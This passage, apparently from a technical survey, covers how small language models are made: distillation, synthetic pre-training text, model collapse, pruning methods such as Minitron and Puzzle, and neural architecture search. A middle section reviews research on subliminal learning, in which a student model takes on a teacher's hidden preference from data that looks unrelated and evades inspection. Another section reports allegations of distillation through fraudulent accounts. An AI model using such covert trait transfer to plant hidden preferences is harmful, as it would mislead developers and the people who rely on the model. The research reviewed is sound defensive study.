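DeepSeek concluded that distillation is the economical way to make small models reason, but that going beyond what current models can do may still take larger base models and more reinforcement learning. Its early trials of reinforcement learning on 7- and 16-billion-parameter models failed because the models began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. A later trial on a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in maths succeeded, so size alone doesn't determine whether a small model can learn this way.

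Newer methods have overtaken DeepSeek's recipe, but not the general approach of training a small model on a larger one's output. Alibaba, for instance, trained its small Qwen3 models on text from a teacher model and then used on-policy distillation. Others have trained DeepSeek's students further. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Small LLMs* (2025) did this for the 1.5-billion-parameter student, using reinforcement learning and only four GPUs.

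### How much synthetic text helps pre-training

DeepSeek's student models had already learned language from ordinary text. Earlier studies reached conflicting conclusions about whether model-written text should also replace some of that ordinary text, partly because each study used its own set-up. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 language models under one protocol, with up to 3 billion parameters and up to 200 billion training tokens.

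The natural text came from an unfiltered web crawl. A 7-billion-parameter model produced the synthetic text, either by rewriting pages from the crawl or by writing new textbook chapters around keywords from it. Kang and colleagues measured each model's loss on 14 kinds of English text and a set of Wikipedia articles.

| Training text | Result compared with web text alone |
|---|---|
| Rewritten pages only | No significant gain |
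| One-third rewritten, two-thirds web | Reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster, with large amounts of data |
| Two-thirds rewritten, one-third web | About the same gain, but slightly less suited to larger models |
| Invented textbooks only | Notably worse |
| One-third textbooks, two-thirds web | Better after about 20 billion tokens, with a smaller advantage for larger models |
| Two-thirds textbooks, one-third web | Worse |

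The best share of rewritten text settled at around 30%. More capable models did not reliably produce better training text, and models larger than about 8 billion parameters did no better than models of that size.

The speed-up applies only to the student's training and leaves out the computation needed to write the text. Suppose the student has 1 billion parameters and the writer has 7 billion, computation per token is proportional to size, and training takes three times as much computation per token as running a model. Writing a third of the student's text then takes 0.8 times as much computation as training the student. Reading the original pages could double the writer's computation. A fivefold saving shrinks to between twofold and threefold for a single student, though a developer can use the same text to train many.

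The web baseline was also weak. Rewriting messy pages into clear English has some of the same effect as filtering for quality, which most developers already do with their web text. The gain over filtered text would probably be smaller.

Kang and colleagues tried to explain the result by counting words. Models had a higher loss on words that were common in the test text but rare in their training text, and no single source covered everything. But the mixtures performed better than the web crawl, even though the crawl had the widest vocabulary and the closest match to the test text, so it remains unclear why a third works so well.

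### Style without ability

In 2023, developers of open models were training them on ChatGPT's answers and announcing that the models nearly matched ChatGPT. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) found that these models copied ChatGPT's style and followed instructions better, but improved little in factual accuracy, programming or problem solving. Paid human raters had trouble noticing these weaknesses because the answers sounded right. The paper concluded that a company with a powerful base model could keep its advantage.

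DeepSeek's student models are the strongest evidence against applying that conclusion to all training on teacher text, since they improved at the kind of problem the earlier models had failed at. The teacher's answers now included thousands of tokens of reasoning, so a student could learn a method as well as a final answer. DeepSeek had also checked most of the answers, and the base models were much stronger than the 2023 ones. Because these things changed at the same time, the comparison can't show how much each contributed.

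The older criticism probably still holds for facts. A student model can learn how to factor polynomials from reasoning steps, but learning the length of one river doesn't help it work out the length of another. The warning about evaluators also still applies. A pipeline that selects student models by how good their answers sound will select for style, whether the judge is a person or a model.

### Losing rare cases

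When developers train a series of models, each on the previous one's output, every round adds new errors. Rare cases are the most likely to be lost. Suppose that one customer message in a thousand concerns a gas leak, and a model that has learned this rate exactly writes 1,000 messages to train the next model. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions a gas leak. If none does, a model trained only on those messages cannot learn that gas leaks exist, and neither can later models in the series.

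Shumailov and colleagues introduced the term "model collapse" for this kind of degeneration in 2023. According to *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024), their work alerted the field to the danger of training round after round on synthetic data alone. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) responded that developers rarely discard old data, and found that collapse did not occur when synthetic data accumulated alongside the real data instead of replacing it.

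A small calculation shows why this makes such a difference. Each "model" is an estimate of an average from a batch of measurements. The first model's expected squared error is set to 1. Each model generates a new batch of the same size, scattered around its own estimate, for the next model to use.

If each new batch replaces the last, every round adds another 1, and the tenth model's error is 10. If the batches accumulate, the tenth model averages all ten, so the newest batch has a weight of only a tenth and adds a hundredth to the error. The total is

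1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/100 = 1.55

The sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, no matter how many rounds follow, even as the share of real data shrinks towards zero.

*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) appears to contradict this. It proves that, for a simplified kind of model, the harm generally persists when real and synthetic data are mixed, unless the synthetic share becomes vanishingly small. But it compares the result with a model trained on the same total amount of data, all of it real. In the example, ten real batches would bring the error down to 0.1, so 1.55 is poor by that standard, though it is reassuring compared with 10. *Position* (2025) argues that much of the dispute comes from using one term for several different outcomes. But a later review, *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (August 2026), still reports both that a small synthetic share can cause collapse and that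 keeping enough real data can prevent it.

The example also leaves out checking, so its synthetic batches contain no information that the first batch lacked. Checking can add information, because an answer that passes a unit test carries some information from the test. Most practical pipelines check their data and run for only one round. Kang and colleagues studied a single round and found no sign of collapse with rewritten text, but mixtures with invented textbooks showed some of the patterns that the theory predicts. It is safer for developers to keep the original data and count how often important rare cases appear in each new set.

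### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a student model acquires a trait of its teacher, such as a fondness for owls, from data with no apparent connection to that trait. Checking such data for errors and unwanted content would seem to turn up nothing.

Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the main experiment. They used a system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation, to tell a teacher that it loved a certain animal and thought about it all the time. The teacher then continued lists of random numbers. After removing everything except properly formatted numbers, they trained a student on 10,000 of the lists. The student started from the same model as the teacher but never saw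 the system prompt. For comparison, they trained another student on numbers from a teacher without the instruction. They then asked both students to name their favourite animal.

The effect appeared unevenly and was strongest for politicians, which Van der Weijden and colleagues had added as a new kind of favourite. The comparison student based on Alibaba's Qwen model named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, while the student of a teacher that favoured Trump named him in about 78%. For three animals, students named the animal less often after training on numbers from a teacher that favoured it. The effect was weaker in a student based on Google's Gemma than in Qwen, and almost absent in one based on Mistral's Ministral.

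Inspecting the numbers would not have revealed the teacher model's preference for pandas. A simple classifier trained to tell that model's lists from ordinary ones scored 0.53, where guessing would score 0.50.

The favoured explanation, given in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), is that an instruction to love cats shifts the model's internal activity in a roughly constant direction, which slightly alters the numbers it writes. A student with the same starting weights can most easily reproduce those choices by learning a similar shift, which also gives it the preference for cats. Training on the same numbers would not push a student with different starting weights in that direction.

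This fits Cloud and colleagues' finding that teacher and student must share a base model. The steering-vector paper tested that condition by training Qwen students on numbers from OLMo, another open model, and OLMo students on numbers from Qwen. After training on numbers from a tiger-loving OLMo teacher, a Qwen student named tigers 2.6% of the time, down from 8.4%. Across three animals and both directions, the largest rise in how often a student named its teacher's favourite animal was 1.3 percentage points.

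Ordinary prose may carry traits between a wider range of models than numbers can. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) cites an experiment in which natural-language text carried a trait between different architectures. The results with numbers suggest little risk for DeepSeek's students, because their starting weights differed from R1's. But those students trained on prose, so the results may not apply to them.

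Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, arguing that the effect comes from using LoRA to train the model. LoRA saves computing resources by keeping a model's weights fixed and training only a small add-on, whose size depends on a setting called the rank. The effect rose and then fell as the rank increased, and disappeared when they trained all the weights.

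The effect also depended on the prompt. Before training, a Qwen model named wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training on numbers generated by a wolf-loving teacher, it named them in 50.4% at the best LoRA rank when tested with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% without that prompt. Van der Weijden and colleagues used LoRA throughout, so their successful reproduction doesn't answer this objection.

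Another follow-up, *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), reports that a judge model can pass a trait to a student through its scores, even when the student trains only on its own writing. Using a model as a judge therefore doesn't remove the risk. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that transfer stays weak for much of a base model's training and rises sharply late in training.

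The effect occurs under specific conditions, and most of the demonstrations gave the teacher an artificially strong preference. Starting the student from a different base model from the teacher's blocks the best-studied form. Developers who can't do that might examine the student instead of its data. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a way to identify acquired traits from a student's LoRA add-on.

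### Disputes over unauthorised distillation

Anyone with access to a commercial model can collect its answers, and several companies say rivals have done so in violation of their terms of service. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic called distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method" but objected to using it to copy a competitor's model. It also warned that the copies would probably lack Claude's safeguards against uses such as developing biological weapons.

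OpenAI made a similar complaint to a committee of the US Congress that month. According to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, OpenAI's letter described a move from copying a model's reasoning to longer pipelines that also generate, clean and rank data.

The alleged scale grew during the year. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) summarises a September report in which Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to operators linked to Alibaba. That is nearly 190 times the number of examples in DeepSeek's 2025 set, though an exchange may not be a usable training example. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* reports that later in September, OpenAI linked the core of another campaign to people at Moonshot.

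Moonshot had earlier denied developing its models through distillation. China's commerce ministry said similar accusations from the American government had no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026). In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, Chen and Zhang (2026) quote Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the charges an attempt to "kick away the ladder". The American companies have also been accused of training on other people's work without permission, according to Computer Weekly.

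The companies have not released account records or server logs that outsiders could check. IBTimes UK points out that similar outputs don't prove copying either. A model can produce outputs similar to another's because web pages in its training data contained the other model's answers, even if nobody queried that model to collect them. DeepSeek says that it trained R1's base model only on web pages and e-books, without deliberately using synthetic data, but that some of the pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models.

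There is better evidence that the practice in general is common. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that companies and universities openly describe using American models to write training data for smaller Chinese ones, as reported in The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. Distillation is not illegal, so the disputes are mostly about contracts. OpenAI's terms generally forbid customers from using its outputs to develop competing models. In July, Chinese officials told their American counterparts that they were willing to act where distillation amounted to theft of intellectual property, but a US official said they made no specific commitments.

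## Cutting a large model down to a smaller one

Developers can also make a small model by pruning a large one, then training what remains to match the original, a step called distillation. The chip maker NVIDIA has published much of the research on this approach, so most of the measurements come from the company that developed the methods.

### What to remove

A language model is a stack of layers, usually a few dozen, and each layer has two parts. The attention part lets a token draw on earlier tokens, using several units called heads that work in parallel. The other part, called an MLP or feed-forward network, processes each token separately with thousands of units called neurons.

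Depth pruning removes whole layers, while width pruning keeps the layers but makes them narrower by removing attention heads, neurons or some of the numbers that represent each token. Both are forms of structured pruning, which removes complete units and leaves an ordinary, smaller network. Setting scattered individual weights to zero can eliminate as many weights, but it makes the model only a little faster on most hardware.

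Quantization stores each weight less precisely without changing the network's shape. A model with 15.6 billion weights takes up 31 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. Storing each weight in 8 bits halves that size, as does removing half the weights, and developers often do both.

Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation*, tested many ways to prune a language model and settled on a recipe called Minitron:

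1. Run the model on 1,024 samples of text and record the output of every head and neuron. Units with small outputs get low scores, because removing them should change little.
2. If layers are to go, score them too. One method removes each layer in turn and measures how much worse the model predicts text. A faster one compares the layer's input with its output, using 1 − cosine similarity. If the two point in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.98, the layer scores only 0.02.
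3. Remove the lowest-scoring units until the model reaches the chosen size.
4. Repair the damage by training the pruned model to match the original's token probabilities.

The repair matters a great deal. The table compares several versions of a 15.6-billion-parameter model, each cut to roughly half the original's size, by how far their probabilities were from the original's (measured by KL divergence).

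| Starting point | Before repair | After 1.8 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and neurons removed | 5.07 | 0.42 |
| Heads, neurons and part of each token's representation removed | 6.33 | 0.37 |
| Whole layers removed | 8.35 | 0.49 |
| New network with random weights | 12.27 | 2.34 |

The version that scored best right after the cut was not the best after repair, so an automated search that scored models before repairing them would have picked the wrong one. Width pruning also beat depth pruning, even though the depth-pruned model had more parameters. A follow-up, *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* (2024), found the same when it cut Meta's Llama 3.1 from 8 billion parameters to about 4 billion.

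### What Minitron saved

Muralidharan and colleagues cut NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 down to a model with 8.3 billion parameters, and then to one with 4.2 billion. MMLU contains multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, GSM8K contains school maths problems, and HumanEval tests programming.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-4 (original) | 15.6 billion | 8 trillion | 66.6 | 48.5 | 35.4 |
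| Minitron 8B | 8.3 billion | 94 billion | 63.8 | 51.3 | 31.6 |
| Minitron 4B | 4.2 billion | 94 billion | 58.6 | 24.1 | 23.3 |
| Nemotron-3 (trained from scratch) | 8.5 billion | 3.8 trillion | 54.7 | 24.0 | 20.7 |

Minitron 8B outscored Nemotron-3 on all three tests with a fortieth of the training tokens. Some of its lead is due to the better model it was pruned from, which belonged to a newer generation than Nemotron-3 and had already been trained on 8 trillion tokens.

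A fairer test trained several 4-billion-parameter models with the same amount of computing. A model that started from random weights scored 24.4% on MMLU and a pruned model with ordinary training scored 24.6%, both about what guessing would give. Distillation raised the pruned model's score to 37.8%, and pruning in two steps, by way of the 8-billion-parameter model, raised it further to 42.5%. The inherited weights therefore helped little on this test unless the original model was also used as the teacher.

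The saving is smaller when the computing used to train the original model is included. Muralidharan and colleagues estimated that a training step takes 4.4, 2.5 and 1.2 units of computing for the models with 15, 8 and 4 billion parameters. Training all three from scratch for the same number of steps takes 8.1 units per step. Training only the largest and deriving the others with a fortieth of the tokens takes 4.4 + 2.5/40 + 1.2/40, or about 4.5. This reduces the computing for the whole family by a factor of 1.8, which is still a large saving for a company that was going to train the largest model anyway.

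### Puzzle: a different replacement for each layer

Minitron narrows every layer by the same amount, although some layers matter more than others. In *Puzzle*, Bercovich, Ronen and colleagues (2024) let a program choose different changes for each layer. They started with a Llama model that has 70 billion parameters in 80 layers. The attention part of each layer could stay as it was, shrink to one of three smaller sizes, be replaced by a single simple operation or be removed, which made six options. The MLP had nine. That gives 54 versions of each layer and about 10¹³⁸ possible models, far too many to train.

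Puzzle avoids training every combination of parts by working on the parts separately. It first trains each alternative part to imitate the one it would replace. Both parts receive the same input, and the alternative's loss is the squared difference between their outputs, divided by the squared size of the original part's output. A perfect imitation has a loss of 0, and a part that always outputs zero has a loss of 1. Puzzle trains attention and MLP alternatives separately, so each layer has 11 alternatives to train instead of dozens of combinations.

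Next, the program puts one alternative at a time into the otherwise intact model and measures how much the model's token probabilities change. It also measures each part's speed and memory use on the actual hardware. A solver then looks for the combination that has the smallest total change while staying within the speed and memory limits.

Suppose a model has three blocks, A, B and C, each of which takes 10 milliseconds, and the whole model must run in 22 milliseconds. Each block has one faster replacement. The replacement for A takes 4 milliseconds and does 0.05 of damage, the one for B takes 5 and does 0.03, and the one for C takes 2 and does 0.07.

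| Blocks replaced | Time (ms) | Total damage | Within 22 ms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 0 | No |
| B | 25 | 0.03 | No |
| A | 24 | 0.05 | No |
| C | 22 | 0.07 | Yes |
| A and B | 19 | 0.08 | Yes |
| B and C | 17 | 0.10 | Yes |
| A and C | 16 | 0.12 | Yes |
| A, B and C | 11 | 0.15 | Yes |

The best choice is to replace only C, even though its replacement does the most damage. A simpler method would divide the time equally among the blocks, start with the easiest one to replace, and pass any unused time to the next. It would replace B, then A, for a total damage of 0.08. If the limit drops to 18 milliseconds, the best choice becomes replacing B and C, which can be worked out without any retraining.

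Bercovich and colleagues tried this simpler method on the 70-billion-parameter model. The model it chose scored 70.7% on MMLU before repair, compared with 78.4% for the solver's model at the same speed. When the solver could only keep or skip each part, its model scored 75.4%. Choosing the alternatives with the most parameters that fit within the limits produced a model that scored 23.1%, so parameter count was a poor guide to quality.

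Adding up the damage from each replacement only approximates the total, because each one learned from the original model's outputs but receives the imperfect outputs of other replacements in the assembled model. A final round of distillation on 45 billion tokens lets the parts adjust to one another. It raised MMLU to 80.2%, compared with 81.7% for the original model.

The finished model has 51 billion parameters and kept 98.4% of the original's accuracy on average, though only 93.4% on a summarisation test. Each GPU produced 1.76 to 2.17 times as much text in the same time as it did with the original, depending on the length of the input and output. These speeds were measured on NVIDIA's H100, a data-centre GPU, with both models stored in 8-bit precision.

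### PostNAS: replacing only the attention

A model with ordinary attention stores data about every earlier token in a cache, which can take more memory than the weights when the text is long. Linear attention instead keeps a summary of fixed size, which saves memory but tends to make the model less accurate. Gu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Jet-Nemotron*, looked for a mix of the two that would keep the accuracy. Their method, PostNAS, starts from a trained model and freezes its MLPs, which hold most of the weights, so the search changes only the attention.

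They started with the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, which has 28 layers. They trained a network that had both ordinary and linear attention in every layer, switching between them at random, and searched for the layers where ordinary attention mattered most. Only two were critical for MMLU, and two or three for finding information in a text. They then compared existing forms of linear attention, designed a new one called JetBlock, and searched over the number and size of its heads. The final model kept ordinary attention in two layers, used attention limited to nearby tokens in two more, and had JetBlock in the other 24. They froze its MLPs for the first 50 billion tokens of training, then trained all the weights on another 350 billion.

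The resulting model, Jet-Nemotron-2B, scored 39.0% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, compared with 37.8% for Qwen3-1.7B, a newer model of similar size. It averaged 49.6% on maths tests, compared with 42.3% for Qwen3-1.7B, but was slightly worse at finding information in a text, scoring 74.2% to Qwen3-1.7B's 76.1%.

The new model is best known for generating text 47 times faster than Qwen3-1.7B. That figure compares total output on one H100 GPU working on as many texts as its memory allows, each with a context of about 64,000 tokens. The new model's smaller cache let the GPU handle 128 texts at once instead of 8, so each text was generated only about three times faster. The advantage in total output rose to 53.6 times at 256,000 tokens and fell to 15.6 times at 4,000. At 4,000 tokens, the new model was only 1.14 times faster at reading its input.

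Qwen3-1.7B also has an unusually large cache for its size. On the H100, Jet-Nemotron was 12 times faster than Qwen2.5, the model it came from. The speedup, again with long contexts, was 8.8 times on a Jetson Orin, which is made for robots and other devices, and 6.5 times on an RTX 3090, a gaming graphics card.

Jet-Nemotron scored 11 points higher than Qwen2.5 in maths, but it had also trained on more maths and programming text. When Gu and colleagues gave both models the same further training data in a separate comparison, the lead was 2.6 points, so the new attention may account for only a small part of the 11-point gain.

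The search took about 10,200 GPU-hours, more than the 8,200 used for the final training. That is far less than pre-training a new model for every candidate would take, but it doesn't include the compute Alibaba used for Qwen2.5.

### The latest models and where pruning fails

Newer versions of these methods work on mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain many small networks called experts and use only a few for each token. *Extending Puzzle for Mixture-of-Experts Reasoning Models with Application to GPT-OSS Acceleration* (2026) applies Puzzle to OpenAI's open models. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (October 2026) describes cutting a model from 120 billion parameters to 74 billion. A small network learned how many of each layer's 512 experts to keep and how wide to make them, while distillation trained the remaining weights. The whole process used 120 billion tokens, and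 the average score on nine tests fell from 57.6 to 54.7.

NVIDIA then quantized the experts to about 2 bits per weight, which reduced the model from 148 gigabytes to 22. In its tests, a larger network at very low precision performed better than a smaller one at higher precision, so NVIDIA relied on quantization for most of the reduction in size. The "24GB" in the model's name covers text only, since the part that processes images needs another 1.7 gigabytes.

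The losses behind this average were uneven. After pruning and further training, but before quantization to 2 bits, the model scored 2% below the original on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and 16% below it on a test of factual recall. After quantization, the factual recall score was 35% below the original's. Facts are probably harder to preserve than methods in this kind of compression, as they are when a student trains on a teacher's text.

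Skills that the repair data leaves out can also suffer. The distillation for the 74-billion-parameter model used only text, and NVIDIA had to restore its ability to interpret images with two further rounds of training. The first Puzzle model, which trained on texts of up to 8,000 tokens, got worse beyond 64,000. Bercovich and colleagues also built a model using only books from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly literary works. Before any final repair, it scored 64.5% on MMLU's science and technology questions, compared with 70.4% for a model built with more varied text. The gap may have been so small because the inherited weights still held much of the knowledge.

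Heavy pruning is riskier. Minitron's maths score fell by more than half, to 24.1%, when it was cut from 8 billion parameters to 4 billion. Qwen2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained separately on 7 trillion tokens, had a reported score of 58.5%. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) found that distillation on about 94 billion tokens had not restored the original reasoning ability of the Llama model from which NVIDIA had removed half the layers. The paper treats this evidence as suggestive because NVIDIA's model differed in several ways from those in the paper's controlled experiments.

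All of these methods also need a large model whose weights the developer can copy. A company that can reach a model only over the internet can collect text from it but can't prune it. The recipe transfers easily to other models with open weights. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026), for example, describes using it to compress a Polish-language model. Puzzle also works without the original training data.

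### What people decided

In these projects, the large model supplied the smaller one's weights and taught it, but did not design it. Search programs made many of the detailed design choices within limits that people set. For Minitron, people chose the target sizes and allowed between 29 and 32 layers and a few standard widths. That left 15 candidates for the larger target size and 18 for the smaller, and a trial run of 1.8 billion tokens on each showed which to train further. For the 74-billion-parameter model, people set the memory limit, listed the allowed sizes for each layer, and reduced the number of experts used per token from 22 to 9 before the search began. Gu and colleagues designed JetBlock themselves.

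People also chose the evaluator, and this affected which model was produced. In one Puzzle experiment on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, Bercovich and colleagues scored the alternatives by their accuracy on half of the MMLU subjects instead of by how much they changed the model's probabilities. The resulting model scored higher on the other half of the subjects (66.2% against 64.9%) but lower on conversation (7.57 out of 10 against 8.06).

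## Searching automatically for an architecture

Minitron and Puzzle start from a large trained model and choose which parts of it to keep. Neural architecture search (NAS) doesn't need a trained model to start from. A program searches through possible networks for one that learns a task well. Researchers were already doing this with hundreds of GPUs in 2016, years before language models could write working code.

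The survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2018) divides each method into three parts: a search space of possible designs, a search method that decides which design to try next, and a way of estimating how good a candidate is. The simplest way to estimate this is to train the candidate and measure its accuracy on new examples. If the estimates are poor, even a good search method will find the wrong network.

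### A space of 1,024 designs

For example, a five-layer network might decide whether a 48 × 48 pixel picture contains a person. Each layer slides small filters over its input, and each filter produces a map of where a particular pattern occurs. If every layer can have 8, 16, 24 or 32 filters, the search space contains 4⁵ = 1,024 designs.

The network has to run on a chip with 64 kilobytes of working memory, or 65,536 bytes. While a layer runs, the chip has to hold both the maps going in and the maps coming out. Suppose that the first two layers produce maps of 48 × 48 one-byte values, and the last three produce maps of 24 × 24. If the first two layers have a and b filters, running the second layer takes

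48 × 48 × (a + b) = 2,304 × (a + b) bytes

so a + b can be at most 28. That leaves three choices for the first two layers: 8 and 8, 8 and 16, or 16 and 8. The last three layers fit at any width. The memory limit therefore cuts the space to 3 × 4³ = 192 designs, and a program can work this out without training anything.

Short proxy runs further reduce the number of candidates. *ENAS* (Khan, Srivastava and Arjunan, 2026), a search program for very small chips, trained each candidate for three passes through 30% of the data, or 0.9 of a full pass. Full training took up to 100 passes. Proxy runs for all 192 designs therefore take about 173 passes, and training the ten most promising in full adds up to 1,000 more. The total is at most about 1,173 passes, compared with up to 19,200 for training all 192 in full.

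The saving is only worthwhile if the proxy runs rank the designs in roughly the right order. Khan and colleagues first tried a single pass and compared the resulting ranking with the one after full training. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree and near 0 when they are unrelated, was only 0.18. With three passes it rose to 0.71, which is high enough for discarding bad designs, but the search can still lose the best one.

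### Reinforcement learning and evolution

Most search spaces are far too large to go through like this. One that Google researchers used in 2018 for 12-layer networks contains about 1.6 × 10²⁹ designs. The search method therefore has to use the results of earlier candidates to choose later ones.

Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small network, the controller, to write designs as strings of choices, such as the size and number of the filters in each layer. One round goes as follows:

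1. The controller generates a design by sampling each choice from its current probabilities.
2. A program builds that network and trains it for 50 passes through 45,000 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories.
3. The network's accuracy on 5,000 other images determines the reward, R.
4. The program changes the controller's weights θ according to how R compares with b, a running average of earlier rewards:

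θ ← θ + η × (R − b) × ∂(Σ ln p)/∂θ

Here η is the learning rate, and the sum runs over the probabilities p that the controller assigned to its choices. If b is 0.80 and a new design scores 0.85, every choice in that design becomes a little more likely, including any that made it worse. The useful choices stand out only after the controller has tried them in many combinations, so the method needs many candidates.

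Zoph and Le trained 12,800 networks for CIFAR-10, with up to 800 GPUs working at once. The survey *AutoML* (2019) gives the duration as 28 days, while a later one, *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), gives two weeks. That puts the total between roughly 270,000 and 540,000 GPU-hours. Even the lower figure is close to what Hugging Face later used, on much faster GPUs, for the main training run of SmolLM3. The controller had only two layers of 35 units, but it designed networks with millions of parameters.

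Evolutionary search does not use a controller. In *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018) kept a population of 100 trained networks. In each cycle, the program picked 25 of them at random, copied the design of the most accurate one, and made a random change to the copy, such as replacing one operation with another. It then trained the new network, added it to the population, and removed the oldest one.

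Earlier versions of this method removed the worst member instead. Removing the oldest keeps the search from settling too early on a few good designs. It also reduces the effect of luck, since a design that scored well by chance soon drops out unless its descendants do well too. Each experiment trained 20,000 networks on 450 GPUs for about seven days, or roughly 76,000 GPU-hours.

### One large network that contains the candidates

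Both methods train each candidate, record one number and throw away the weights. In *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing*, Pham, Guan and colleagues (2018) avoided most of this training by building one large network that contains every candidate. The program creates a candidate by switching on only some of the large network's connections and operations. Candidates that use the same operation in the same place share its weights.

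The search alternates between training the shared weights, using one candidate at each step, and training a controller like Zoph and Le's, with each candidate's accuracy on the shared weights as the reward. At the end, the program trains the best candidate from scratch. The search took less than 16 hours on one GPU and found a network with an error of 2.89% on CIFAR-10. An earlier search that used at least 32,400 GPU-hours had reached 2.65%.

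The estimates are less reliable than those from separate training. *Understanding Neural Architecture Search Techniques* (2019) points out that sharing weights keeps any single candidate from reaching its best performance, because the weights must also serve all the others. A design that would do very well with its own weights may therefore look mediocre.

Cai, Gan and colleagues (2019), in *Once-for-All*, trained the shared weights well enough to use them in the finished model. Their large network has five units, and each can use two, three or four layers. Each layer can have one of three filter sizes and one of three widths, giving nine options. A unit can take 9² + 9³ + 9⁴ = 7,371 forms, so five units allow 7,371⁵, or about 2 × 10¹⁹, designs. All of them share the same 7.7 million parameters.

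Cai and colleagues trained the largest version first, then continued training while gradually allowing smaller filters, fewer layers and narrower layers. During this second stage, the smaller versions learned from both the true labels and the largest version's probabilities, as in ordinary distillation. To choose a network for a particular phone, a program ran an evolutionary search over the designs, using a model to predict each one's accuracy and a table of measured timings to predict its speed.

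For Google's Pixel 1 phone, the chosen network scored 76.0% on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and took 58 milliseconds per picture. MobileNetV3, a leading network for phones at the time, scored 75.2% at the same speed. When Cai and colleagues trained their chosen designs from scratch, the results were worse, so some of the advantage came from the inherited weights rather than the architecture.

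A large network can help select a small one without any language model. In Once-for-All, the large network helps train the small one, supplies its weights and reduces the compute needed to test it. People define the search space, and every candidate is part of the large network, so the large network doesn't propose any designs. PostNAS, which produced Jet-Nemotron, searches in much the same way.

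Once-for-All takes less computation in total than ProxylessNAS, an earlier method, when a company needs networks for three or more devices. Training its large network took about 1,200 GPU-hours and preparing the search took another 40, while ProxylessNAS took about 500 GPU-hours for each new device.

### Fitting a network to a tiny chip

Hardware-aware search treats memory, speed or energy as limits that a design must meet. On a microcontroller, the weights are kept in permanent storage, called flash, and the feature maps passed between layers are kept in working memory, called SRAM, which usually runs out first.

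Shrinking a phone network to fit on a microcontroller leaves much of the chip's memory unused. *MCUNet* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2020) started from MobileNetV2, a network designed by hand for phones. Even with 8-bit numbers, MobileNetV2 needed 5.3 times the 320 kilobytes of SRAM on a common microcontroller. In a shrunken version, one part still needed 2.2 times as much memory as the average part, so shrinking the network until that part fit made the other parts smaller than they had to be.

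Their program first chooses a search space. It considers 12 picture sizes and nine overall widths, which give 108 spaces, each with about 3.3 × 10²⁵ designs. It samples 1,000 designs from each space, discards those that don't fit in memory, and calculates how much arithmetic the rest do. It keeps the space whose remaining designs do the most arithmetic on average, because networks of the same family tend to be more accurate when they do more arithmetic. It then trains a weight-sharing network and searches within that space.

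Lin and colleagues also wrote new software for running networks on the chip, which used less memory and left room for larger networks. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet with 320 kilobytes of SRAM and 1 megabyte of flash.

| Network | Existing software | New software |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2, scaled down | 35.2% | 47.4% |
| ProxylessNAS phone network, scaled down | 49.5% | 56.4% |
| Found by MCUNet's search | 55.5% | 61.8% |

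The new software alone added 12.2 points to MobileNetV2, a large gain from a part of the system that most architecture searches treat as fixed.

These networks only had to fit in memory, with no limit on time. When the chip had to process five pictures per second, the best accuracy fell to 49.9%. At ten per second it was 40.5%. On a larger chip, with 512 kilobytes of SRAM and 2 megabytes of flash, accuracy reached 70.7% with 4-bit numbers. On Warden's speech recordings, with 35 words to tell apart, a network from the same search scored 91% at ten inputs per second.

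Khan and colleagues, whose own search program needs no GPU, report that MCUNet's search takes about 300 GPU-hours. They compared their program with NanoNAS, an older program of the same kind, on Visual Wake Words, a standard test of whether a model can tell if a picture contains a person. They averaged the results over 53 combinations of chip and picture size.

| | NanoNAS | Khan and colleagues |
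|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 72.7% | 71.9% |
| Working memory | 40.4 KB | 12.1 KB |
| Flash storage | 14.0 KB | 53.8 KB |
| Multiplications per picture | 1.77 million | 2.56 million |
| Search time | 102 minutes | 42 minutes |

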